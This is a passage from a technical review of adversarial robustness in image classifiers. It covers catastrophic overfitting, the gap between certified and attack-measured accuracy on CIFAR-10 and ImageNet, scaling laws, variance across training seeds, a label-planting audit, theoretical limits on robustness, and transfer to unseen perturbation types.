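Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, make similar assumptions to study probabilistic robustness, the chance that a prediction stays correct under a random change. In the flat example this is about 74%, although an adversarial example exists. Their theorem bounds the gap between the worst-case loss on n training inputs and on new ones, after T steps of gradient descent with shrinking step sizes:

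$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \frac1n + T\cdot\frac{2a^2+nab}{c\,(n-1)} .$$

Here a = 2L_θ, b = 4βε + 2L_θ and c = 2β_θ + L_θ². L_θ limits how fast the scores change with the weights. β limits how fast the scores' gradients with respect to the weights change with the input, and β_θ limits how fast those gradients change with the weights.

For large n the right-hand side is close to Tab/c, so it doesn't shrink as the data grow. If all three constants were 1 and ε were 8/255, the bound would exceed 1,400 after 1,000 steps, whereas a ten-class model that guesses at random has a loss of 2.3. The formula is more useful for explaining why adversarial training overfits than for predicting a particular model's loss. Even if the gap were zero, the model could be equally fragile on training images and new ones.

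Convergence theorems have a similar limitation. Sinha and colleagues prove that, when the penalty γ is high enough, training with their penalised loss approaches a point where the gradient with respect to the weights is close to zero. The average squared gradient norm falls in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of training steps, apart from a fixed error due to inexact attacks. For a deep network, such a point may still have a high loss. One can compute their robustness bound for any weights, so it doesn't depend on convergence.

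### Catastrophic overfitting

Training against a one-step attack takes little compute, but catastrophic overfitting can set in abruptly. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) followed a network trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around the 23rd pass through the data, its accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

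Early in training, the gradient was roughly constant within the budget, so FGSM came close to finding the worst change, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. But a network can lower the one-step loss either by becoming robust or by making its loss so curved that the one-step attack produces a harmless change. The flat example is an extreme case of the second, because FGSM returns the unaltered image with a loss of 0.1, which leaves training almost nothing to correct.

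Qin and colleagues had seen the same pattern a year earlier. Networks trained with one or two PGD steps had a D of around 10 and 0% accuracy under the strongest attack tested. With four or more steps, D was around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%. Their linearity penalty prevented the collapse even with a two-step search, and accuracy was 44.5%.

A popular remedy was to start FGSM from a random point, on the theory that varied attacks are harder to overfit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion show that the random start helps mainly by shrinking the average change to the image, which makes the straight-line approximation more accurate. Plain FGSM with its step cut to 7/255 did about as well as FGSM with a random start (45.4% against 45.6%). At a budget of 10/255, the random start no longer prevented the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose GradAlign, which penalises differences between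 the gradient at an image and at random points nearby. GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting in their tests, even at larger ℓ∞ budgets.

GradAlign doesn't solve the problem for sparse attacks. Zhong and colleagues found that their one-step attack alters the wrong pixels, so adjusting the size of the changes doesn't help. *SORA* (2026) surveys other remedies, including added noise and adaptive step sizes.

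*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* examines the collapse in terms of the weights. The experiment saved the weights and their running average every 100 batches, and the average stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The training loss was thus nearly flat in the weights along a path from a robust network to a fragile one, so gradient descent had little slope to follow back to the robust weights.

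The proposed fix resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack on held-out images drops sharply. It needs a base training method whose averaged weights stay robust, and it fails with plain FGSM training. With a suitable base method, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none did with it. Detecting the collapse requires a separate attack that is strong enough, because accuracy under a three-step attack was still 86% after the collapse.

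Catastrophic overfitting occurs when the attack's lower bound on the worst-case loss falls but the true worst-case loss doesn't. Another way to prevent it is to add an upper bound to the training loss. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) combined one-step attacks with interval bounds in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*. The combination prevented catastrophic overfitting in standard CIFAR-10 set-ups when tuned for this purpose, and in some of them it matched training with five-step PGD.

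### A test for smoothness theorems

A theorem about the loss guarantees that a trained network is robust only if we know the theorem's constant for that network, the constant holds over the whole region the attacker may use, and the theorem bounds the quantity that decides the prediction.

| Result | Constant known? | Whole allowed region? | Decides the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local-linearity bound | No, a search estimates D | Only if the search finds the true maximum | Yes, if the bound on the loss stays below 0.69 |
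| Price on distance | Only with a proven limit on curvature | Yes, given that limit, but useful only for small changes | For single inputs with a low enough bound; the main result covers an average |
| TRADES bound | No, a search estimates the maximum | Only if the search finds the true maximum | It bounds the error rate, for two classes |
| Smoothness in the weights | No, the theorems assume it | No, it concerns changes to the weights | No |
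| Lipschitz certificate | Yes, from the layers | Yes | Yes, through the margin |

The last question matters even if the answers to the first two are yes. If a two-class model has a margin of 3 for the correct class and an attack changes it to a margin of 3 for the wrong class, the cross-entropy loss rises by 3. Dividing all of the model's scores by 100 makes the loss much smoother in the input everywhere, and the same attack then raises the loss by only 0.03, but it still flips the prediction. The radius certified by a Lipschitz bound doesn't change because, as Chiron and colleagues point out, dividing the scores shrinks the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor.

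## How far apart are proved and measured robustness?

On CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the best measured robust accuracy is about 74%, while the best certified accuracy for a ReLU network is about 35%. This 39-point gap partly reflects differences between the two networks, which were trained in different ways on very different amounts of data. On a single network, the gap between measured and certified accuracy can range from about one point to more than seventy.

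### The leading figures

The measured results below come from Bunzel's July 2026 survey of RobustBench. The certified results come from Hu and colleagues, De Palma, and Carlini and colleagues, who used smoothing with a diffusion model.

| Images | Norm and budget | Evidence | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | Certified | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
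| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | Certified | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | AutoAttack | MeanSparse | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | Certified | De Palma's student | 81.6% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Certified | De Palma's student | 55.2% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | AutoAttack | MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | Certified | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
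| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | Certified, statistical | Smoothing with a diffusion model | At least 71.1% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | Certified | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | AutoAttack | MeanSparse | 78.8% | 62.1% |

If we use MeanSparse's best known robust accuracy of 73.1% instead of 75.3%, the record on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is the 74% reached by the network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The ten most robust networks on this list average 93.7% accuracy on unaltered images.

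LipNeXt's proved 81.7% is for an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, which limits the length of the whole change to 0.14. The measured 75.3% is for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows changes about twelve times as long, so the higher proved figure doesn't show greater robustness.

Proved and measured robustness to ℓ2 changes on CIFAR-10 can be roughly compared at a radius of 0.5. LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at the smaller radius of 108/255. Certified accuracy can only fall as the radius grows, so at 0.5 LipNeXt is at least 31 points below the 87.3% measured for MeanSparse. Dhar and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 56.7% at exactly 0.5 for HyCAS, but the radius that HyCAS returns is not always valid.

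Smoothing still has the highest certified accuracy at larger ℓ2 radii. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues had already reached 37% in 2019, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt. However, LipNeXt gives an exact guarantee from a single run of the network.

For ℓ∞ changes at 8/255, 35.1% is the best result only among ReLU networks, and Lipschitz-based networks do better. Certified training is much further behind on larger images. De Palma certified only 14.1% of ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels at a budget of 1/255, with 28.6% accuracy on unaltered images.

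### Where the gap comes from

Certified robustness can be lower than measured robustness for three reasons. The proof may fail on images whose predictions are stable, the attack may miss adversarial examples, or making the network certifiable may have reduced its robustness.

A complete verifier can show how much of the gap on a single network comes from loose proofs and how much from weak attacks. In the earlier example, 15 of the 100 images were undecided, and the verifier would decide them all given enough time. If it proved 11 stable and found adversarial examples for the other 4, loose bounds would account for 11 points of the gap and the weak attack for 4.

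The verifier runs out of time on large networks. Researchers can then try a tighter bound and a stronger attack, and see whether the proved or the measured robustness changes.

For a Lipschitz network, one can also compare each certified radius with the size of the smallest change that fools the network. Brau and colleagues describe a two-class design in which the two are equal. Near the boundary, its score changes by exactly one unit per unit of distance, so the score equals the distance to the boundary. Where the score changes more slowly, the certificate underestimates that distance.

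To measure how much accuracy a network loses when it is trained to be provably robust, we need a second network with the same architecture and training images that was trained without that goal. De Palma's teacher serves as this comparison for the student. At 8/255, the teacher classified 78.2% of unaltered images correctly and 41.6% under AutoAttack, but the verifier certified none of the 500 images tested. The student classified 55.1% of unaltered images correctly and 36.8% under AutoAttack, and the verifier certified 35.8% of the same 500 images.

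Making robustness provable thus lowered ordinary accuracy by 23 points but measured robustness by only about 5. Averaged over six training runs, the student's accuracy under attack was 1.3 points above its certified accuracy, so very few inputs withstood the attack without being certified.

Of the 39-point gap, about 1 point consists of undecided images and about 5 points are lost in making robustness provable. The remaining 32 or so separate De Palma's small teacher from the record network, which is far larger and trained on 300 million generated images. Some of those 32 points may be failures that attacks have missed, since nobody has certified either network. We also don't know whether certified training would gain as much from the same resources. Still, comparing the two headline figures clearly exaggerates how much robustness is lost by requiring a proof.

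### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Robust networks that nobody tries to certify also lose accuracy on unaltered images. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10, 5.9 points above MeanSparse. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust models were less accurate on unaltered images by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 for the ℓ∞ budget, 3.5 on CIFAR-10 for the ℓ2 budget, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

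About half of these comparisons use a related architecture because no figure exists for the exact one. The exact matches alone give losses of 7.9, 4.0, 14.0 and 8.5 points, so the overall pattern holds. One exception is the leading CIFAR-10 network under the ℓ2 budget, which scores 95.5% on unaltered images, compared with 95.3% for a related ordinary network, although the two differ in depth and width.

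### More data and more computing power

Measured robustness has improved steadily but has required increasing computation. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 44% for Mądry and colleagues' network to 71% six years later. It also found that extra computation helps adversarial training less than ordinary training.

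Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict where this leads. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, then fitted a formula for the loss:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E .$$

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, while E is the loss that remains no matter how large both become. B and E also depend on how realistic the generated images are.

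Their best network used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and beat the previous record by 3 points. According to the fitted formula, accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with an unlimited supply of perfect training images. They estimate this would take 25,000 leading processors 3,000 years.

The estimate of 10³⁰ extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude, so the exact number is unreliable. It also assumes that researchers keep using the same kind of network and training, and a better method could lower it. Bartoldson and colleagues, for example, matched the previous record with 20% less training computation by choosing better sizes for the network and dataset.

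One explanation for the 90% plateau is that some attacked images no longer fit their original labels. In a small test, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images that AutoAttack had produced against their best network. They estimate that this problem affects roughly a tenth of the images, so people would also score only about 90%. One altered picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to the people who saw it, but the benchmark still counts "horse" as the only right answer. A score well above 90% might therefore mean that a network fails to respond to changes that should alter its answer. The same would be true of certified accuracy at this budget.

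Certified robustness also depends on the amount of training data. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found that robust performance rose reliably with the number of training images on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits, and they call data the main factor.

Hu and colleagues likewise found that adding generated images to the training set of a LipNeXt network with 256 million weights raised its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 79.2% at a radius of 36/255, and from 43.3% to 54.9% at 108/255. Without the generated images, increasing the network from 64 million to 256 million weights raised accuracy on unaltered images from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%.

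These gains may require increasingly large amounts of data. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports a logarithmic law for measured robustness, in which ten times as much data lowers the attack success rate by only about 3.2% on average, while a network ten times larger lowers it by about 13.4%. If certified accuracy also grows logarithmically, each further gain of the same size will need another tenfold increase in data.

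### Variation between training runs

A certified accuracy often comes from a single trained network, and training depends on a random seed that sets the initial weights, among other things. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits with different seeds, stopping each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy. They then ran a branch-and-bound verifier for up to five minutes on each of 100 test images.

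At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007, the verifier certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across the ten networks. The standard deviation of the networks' ordinary accuracy was just 0.06 points. On a second task, detecting frost in images of the Martian surface, the standard deviation of certified accuracy reached 11.8 points.

Choosing the best-performing seed is not a reliable fix. On the digits, networks that did well on half of the test images also did well on the other half, but on the Mars pictures the correlation between the two halves was as low as 0.31.

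Le and Cao compare this variation with the gains reported in eleven papers on certified robustness, none of which gave a confidence interval. The largest gain was 9.85 points, so they consider such improvements unconvincing. That conclusion goes too far, because their networks had ordinary training, which does nothing to keep a verifier's bounds tight.

They also measured the variation at budgets where certified accuracy falls steeply. On the digits, average certified accuracy dropped from 81.6% at a budget of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. A network that stays provable up to a budget just 0.001 larger than another network can therefore score about 30 points higher.

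Networks trained to be certifiable seem much more consistent between runs. De Palma's 95% confidence intervals over six runs on CIFAR-10 were ±0.24 points at 2/255 and ±0.50 at 8/255. The 0.9-point gain from imitating a teacher at 2/255 is therefore convincing, but the gain of less than 0.2 points at 8/255 could easily be chance. Le and Cao are right that papers should report such intervals.

### Weak spots that an average hides

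Averages over test images hide variation too. Jung and Szyller devised an audit that deliberately creates weak spots and then attacks them:

1. Train a reference network and find the training images that a small change seems most likely to push into another class.
2. Relabel these images, 1% of the training set, with the most likely wrong class. Leave the pictures themselves unchanged.
3. Train the defended network on this altered set.
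4. Take the planted images to which the network now gives the false label, and run PGD within the budget to bring back the true label.

With ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the network learned the false label for 67.4% of the planted images. The attack recovered the true label for 91.1% of those at 8/255 and for 61% at 4/255. On normal images, the attack succeeded 36.8% of the time.

This doesn't mean that the network's true attack success rate is 91.1%. An attack on a planted image pushes it towards the class of similar, correctly labelled images, whereas a normal attack pushes an image away from that class. The audit also selects images close to the boundary, but this explains only part of the difference. When Jung and Szyller relabelled random images instead in a test with TRADES, they still recovered 53.9% of those the network learned, compared with a normal attack success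 rate of 39.2%.

The comparison between defences also depends on the denominator. As a share of all planted images, the attack recovered 63% for TRADES and 61% for ordinary adversarial training, so the audit gives little reason to prefer either. The main audit figures count only the images whose false labels the network had learned, which was 98% of them for TRADES. On that measure TRADES looks much stronger, with 64.3% recovered against 91.1% for ordinary adversarial training.

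The audit shows that a network can have fragile answers that its overall score doesn't reveal. Robust accuracy on the normal test set was 49.4% without planted images and 51.3% with them. The audit can't show how often such weak spots arise from honest labels, or whether an attacker without access to the training data could find them.

The results are more reassuring for certified models, because no attack succeeded inside a certified radius. Under randomised smoothing, the average certified ℓ2 radius was 0.449 for normal images and 0.061 for planted ones. Under CROWN-IBP, which trains with a mixture of interval and linear bounds, the average ℓ∞ radii were 0.046 and 0.009. A small or missing radius was also a warning that an individual image was fragile.

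### Is robustness limited in principle?

The slow progress has led some researchers to suspect a ceiling that no training method can raise. One argument comes from geometry. Suppose the data are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, and a classifier is wrong on a share μ of it. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever direction one calls north. This is an example of concentration of measure. Even if all the errors are packed into a cap around the north pole, a typical point is only about

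$$\frac{|\Phi^{-1}(\mu)|}{\sqrt d}$$

away from an error. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only doubles it, to 0.21.

The essay *ironing out the squiggles* describes an experiment on such data by Justin Gilmer and colleagues. They trained a network on a million points to tell apart two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network made no errors on 10 million random samples, yet most axes of its ellipsoidal boundary had the wrong length and crossed one of the spheres, so it misclassified some points on the spheres.

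The geometric argument applies only to classifiers that make some errors, and only to data spread out in this way. In the experiment, a boundary at radius 1.15 would classify every point correctly and stay 0.15 away from all of them, so a robust classifier exists that training failed to find.

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that robustness can conflict with accuracy. In a version of their example, an input has one strong feature, either +1 or −1, that matches the label 95% of the time. It also has 10,000 weak features, each averaging +0.03 or −0.03, depending on the label, with random noise of standard deviation 1.

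Averaging the weak features gives the right label 99.9% of the time, but an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can reverse the average of every weak feature, which makes the same rule wrong 99.9% of the time. Relying on the strong feature gives 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of the strong feature. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

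The conflict is built into this example, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the attacker can reverse everything else. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that in standard image collections, images from different classes are more than twice the usual budget apart, so no allowed change can bring an image closer to another class than to its own. A classifier that picks the nearest class would then be both accurate and robust.

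Prach and Lampert add that human vision is already both accurate and robust. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people score 90% at 8/255. This suggests that the claim is only roughly true for perturbations of that size, but 90% is still well above the best network's score.

A robust classifier can exist even if a network can't learn it from a realistic number of examples. Prach and Lampert prove this with inputs made of many large features, each +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. The label is an arbitrary function of the large features, and the sign of the tiny feature always equals the label. A classifier that uses the tiny feature is perfectly accurate, but an attacker can set that feature to zero. A robust classifier has to use the large features instead, and one learned from examples does no better than chance on combinations missing from its training data.

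Twenty-six large features can combine in 67 million ways. A million training examples cover at most 1.5% of these combinations, so average robust accuracy stays below 51% for any learning method. Each additional large feature doubles the number of examples needed to cover the same share.

Real images have far more structure than an arbitrary function, so we can't use the theorem to work out how much data is needed for CIFAR-10. But Prach and Lampert found signs of the same problem there. An ordinary classifier can reach high accuracy using only directions in pixel space that contain a tiny share of the variation between images, too little for a robust classifier to use. Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 could fit the training images robustly but failed on new ones. This suggests a shortage of data, or of good built-in assumptions about images, more than a limit on what such networks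 can represent.

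## Does robustness to one kind of attack carry over to unseen kinds?

Robust accuracy applies to one norm and one budget, and an attacker may choose another. A certificate for one norm also gives some guarantee for every other norm, because limiting the size of a change in one norm limits its size in all of them.

### Converting a certificate to another norm

Suppose a certificate covers every change with an ℓp norm of at most r. What is the largest s such that it also covers every change with an ℓq norm of at most s?

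If q is smaller than p, as in going from ℓ2 to ℓ1, then s = r. When a change is scaled so that its ℓq size is 1, no entry can exceed 1, so raising the entries to the higher power p can only shrink them, and the ℓp size is also at most 1. A larger s is impossible because a change to a single colour value has the same size in every norm.

If q is larger than p, as in going from ℓ2 to ℓ∞, the worst change moves all d values equally. Moving each value by t gives an ℓp size of t·d^(1/p) and an ℓq size of t·d^(1/q), where 1/∞ counts as zero. No other change has a larger ratio between the two sizes, so r has to shrink by that ratio. One formula covers both cases:

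$$s = \min\big(1,\; d^{\,1/q-1/p}\big)\cdot r .$$

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 colour values, so √d is about 55. The table converts the two usual budgets and an ℓ1 budget that is common in training against several norms.

| Certificate | Covers in ℓ∞ | Covers in ℓ2 | Covers in ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 radius 2000/255 | 0.65/255 | 0.14 | 7.8 |

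An ℓ2 certificate at the usual budget thus covers less than a third of the usual ℓ∞ budget, and an ℓ∞ certificate covers only a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 budget. A network may be robust well beyond these limits, but the certified radius alone doesn't prove it.

Measured robustness can fall just as sharply when the attacker can use a different norm. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) trained a network against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5 on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Its accuracy was 85.0% under that attack and 0.0% when the attacker could also make ℓ∞ changes of up to 12/255.

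### Rotations, colour changes and patches

Conversion works between norms because a small enough ℓq ball always fits inside an ℓp ball. Many harmless-looking changes don't fit inside a small ball of any kind. On a CIFAR-10 picture, for example:

- Brightening every colour value by 0.05 is a change of about 13/255 in ℓ∞ and 2.8 in ℓ2.
- Turning one mid-grey pixel white, the smallest possible patch, is a change of 0.5 in ℓ∞ and 0.87 in ℓ2.
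- If the left half of a picture is darker than the right half by 0.5, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes a column of 32 pixels. The change is 0.5 in ℓ∞ and 4.9 in ℓ2.

All three changes exceed both customary budgets. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 would cover them, but every picture lies within 0.5 of a uniform grey image. A classifier certified at that radius for every picture would have to give them all the same class as the grey image, so it could recognise only one class.

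Cullen and colleagues warn that ℓp certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. Certifying robustness to a limited range of rotation angles requires a separate proof, and the defender must first anticipate rotations as an attack.

### A new search or a new threat model

An attack can be new because it searches the same set of allowed changes more effectively, or because it uses changes that the old threat model excluded. AutoAttack was new in the first way, and it lowered the measured accuracy of dozens of defences without allowing larger changes. A patch attack on a network trained to resist ℓ∞ changes is new in the second way, and so is an ℓ∞ attack at 9/255 on a network certified at 8/255.

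| Evidence for the defence | Better search, same threat model | New threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Still holds | Holds only for changes that fall within the certified radius |
| Measured accuracy | May fall | May fall |

As De Palma puts it, a verified prediction is safe from any attack within the allowed set, while adversarial training typically gives robustness to the types of attack used in training. The main practical advantage of a proof is therefore that no better search method can find a successful attack within that threat model. Robustness under a different threat model needs new evidence, whether or not the network is certified.

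### How far measured robustness carries over

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used a hundred ImageNet classes to train 48 networks against eight attacks. Three of the attacks made ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes to the image. The other five warped it, altered its JPEG-compressed form, or added fog, snow or a striped texture called Gabor noise. For each attack, the attacker used gradients to find the most damaging version.

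For each attack, they divided a network's accuracy by the best accuracy achieved by training directly against that attack, so a score of 100 means the network did as well as the best one trained against it. Their unforeseen score averages these scores over the six attacks other than ℓ∞ and ℓ2.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | ℓ∞ score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
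| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Some robustness carries over, since ℓ∞ training at 4/255 tripled the score against unforeseen attacks. Compared with training at 4/255, training at 16/255 raised the ℓ∞ score by 17 points but lowered the unforeseen score by 5, so someone who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would choose the network that does worse against unforeseen ones. Training against ℓ2 changes carried over better, though it didn't help against fog. Training against both norms took twice the computation and added 0.2 points.

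*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019), a later revision of the same paper, introduces 18 new attacks and tests networks on all thousand ImageNet classes. Its main measure is average accuracy under eight attacks, at a strength where people in a separate study could still recognise the images. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 1.6%. Training it against ℓ∞ changes raised this to 10.0%, and training it against ℓ2 changes raised it to 13.9%.

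A newer network, ConvNeXt-V2-large, scored 19.2% without any adversarial training, although its accuracy under an ordinary ℓ∞ attack was zero. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ℓ∞ training, because the networks also differ in size, design and training data. Among ConvNeXt networks of roughly the same size, the ordinary one scored 9.7% and the one trained against ℓ∞ changes scored 22.3%. ℓ∞ training does help against unseen attacks, but better general training can produce a similar benefit.

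Accuracy varied widely between the attacks behind that 22.3% average. The ℓ∞-trained ConvNeXt correctly classified 47.9% of images overlaid with a wood-grain pattern and 39.0% of those altered in JPEG form, but only 2.5% of those overlaid with coloured polygons. Dai and colleagues found a similar split on CIFAR-10 when they let the attacker choose, for each image, between the ℓ∞ changes used in training and one other kind of change. Accuracy stayed at 47.5% when the other kind was a small colour shift, but fell to 4.4% when it was warping, which moves pixels by small distances.

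Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest test, *MultiRobustBench*. They used nine types of attack, at 20 strengths each, on 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks, none of which had trained on all nine. They too scored each network by dividing its accuracy by that of a network trained directly on the attack. The best average score was 67.8 out of 100, but no network scored above 3.3 on the attack it handled worst. The two warping attacks were the hardest, with top scores of 38.5 and 50.4.

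Since the divisor is at most 100%, a score of 3.3 means an accuracy of 3.3% or less. A program that answered "cat" for every picture would be right 10% of the time under any attack, so it would score higher than all 16 defences. The result shows how badly the defences fail in the worst case, but also that a worst-case score is meaningful only alongside accuracy on unaltered images.

Some changes that help against a known attack did little against unseen kinds. In one set of tests, larger networks did worse than smaller ones of the same family. Adding a million generated training images improved the average score but left the worst-case score about the same.

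Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, tested ten CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench ℓ∞ leaderboard in several norms. Averaged over norms, their robust accuracy was 12.3 points lower than in ℓ∞ alone, and in each model's weakest norm it was 23.5 points lower. The weakest norm was ℓ1. These drops depend on the perturbation budget chosen for each norm, and there is no common scale for choosing ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets that are equally hard. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks were also each a single, older method, so stronger attacks might find larger drops. Still, this result agrees with every other test in showing that a leaderboard figure for one norm overstates robustness to a mixture.

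### Training against several norms, or against perceived difference

The obvious remedy is to train against more kinds of attack. In the simplest version, the trainer attacks each image in every chosen norm and trains on whichever result has the highest loss. A more elaborate method, by Divyam Madaan and colleagues, trains a second network to generate the perturbations. A model trained this way on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 perturbations, with extra data, ranks first by average score in MultiRobustBench and has 88.9% accuracy on unaltered images.

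Kaufmann and colleagues report that this method raised average accuracy under their CIFAR-10 attacks to 51.1%, from 21.4% for the best network trained on a single norm. That comparison seems too generous, because elsewhere in the same paper a network trained only on ℓ2 changes reaches 45.8%, and one trained with 50 million generated images reaches 51.2%. Against those figures, training on several norms gains about 5 points at most, and extra data can gain as much.

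Perceptual adversarial training, which Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues published in 2021, replaces the list of norms with one broad measure called LPIPS. LPIPS passes two images through an image network and measures how far apart the network's internal values are. This distance follows human judgements of similarity better than an ℓp norm does. During training, attacks can change an image in any way that keeps its LPIPS distance from the original below a limit.

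A CIFAR-10 network trained this way had 71.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 64.5% under warping, according to figures that Dai and colleagues reproduce. Accuracy fell to 27.8% when an attacker could choose for each image among warping, recolouring, ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 and ℓ2 changes of 1. That is much better than training in a single norm, which usually gives an accuracy of a few per cent against such a mixture. But the attacks were not entirely unseen, because the LPIPS limit already allowed a large share of these changes.

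More worryingly, the same network kept only 9.8% accuracy against an attack using the distance measure it was trained on, at half the training limit. This attack searches more thoroughly than the fast version used in training but stays within the same threat model, so a certificate would have ruled out this kind of failure.

### What links a known attack to an unseen one

Dai and colleagues also asked when robustness to a known attack must carry over. Let S(x) be the set of images that the known attacker can make from x, and T(x) the larger set available to the real one. Write L_S and L_T for the average worst-case losses over these sets. The network consists of a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier that uses those numbers. The variation of h is

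$$V(h,T) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)} \|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Big],$$

the furthest apart that an attacker can push the features of two allowed images, averaged over the data. If the classifier has a Lipschitz constant of σ and the loss one of ρ, then

$$L_T - L_S \;\le\; \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T).$$

This holds because, for each x, the worst image in T and the worst image in S both lie in T, so their features differ by at most the maximum above. The loss can change by at most ρσ times that difference.

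The bound can be very loose. For the cross-entropy loss, ρ is √2. If h outputs the class scores directly, then σ = 1, and a variation of 2 allows the loss to rise by 2.8. A bound this large is not useful, because random guessing among ten classes gives a smaller loss.

A more basic problem is that nobody can compute V(h,T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function, an increasing function s with s(0) = 0 such that

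$$V(h,T) \le s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

for every feature extractor that the training method could produce. This is the assumption that links the known attack to the unseen one. It means that if features barely move under the known attack, they barely move under the unseen one either.

For linear features and ℓp attacks, Dai and colleagues prove that such a function exists and is a straight line. This follows from converting one norm to another. On CIFAR-10, for example, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74, which is 3.5 times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Linear features change in proportion to the input, so they vary at most 3.5 times as much under the ℓ∞ attack as under the usual ℓ2 attack.

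The assumption can fail for other features. If S contains only the unaltered image, as in ordinary training, the variation over S is zero for every network, whatever the variation over T. The assumption can also fail after training against a real attack. Suppose every pixel in the data has brightness 0.1 or 0.9, and a feature is 0 when the first pixel is below 0.4, 1 when it is above 0.6, and rises linearly in between. Two ReLUs can compute this feature. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can't move it, so its variation over S is zero, but shifting the picture by one pixel can move it from 0 to 1, which no function with s(0) = 0 allows.

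So the assumption can't hold for all networks on all data, even if it roughly holds for those that training tends to produce. Dai and colleagues checked this for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks by saving 315 versions of networks during training. In every pairing, the variation under the larger threat model stayed below a straight line with a modest slope. This is encouraging evidence for ℓp attacks, but it doesn't guarantee that other networks will stay below the line, and the plots don't include warping or patches.

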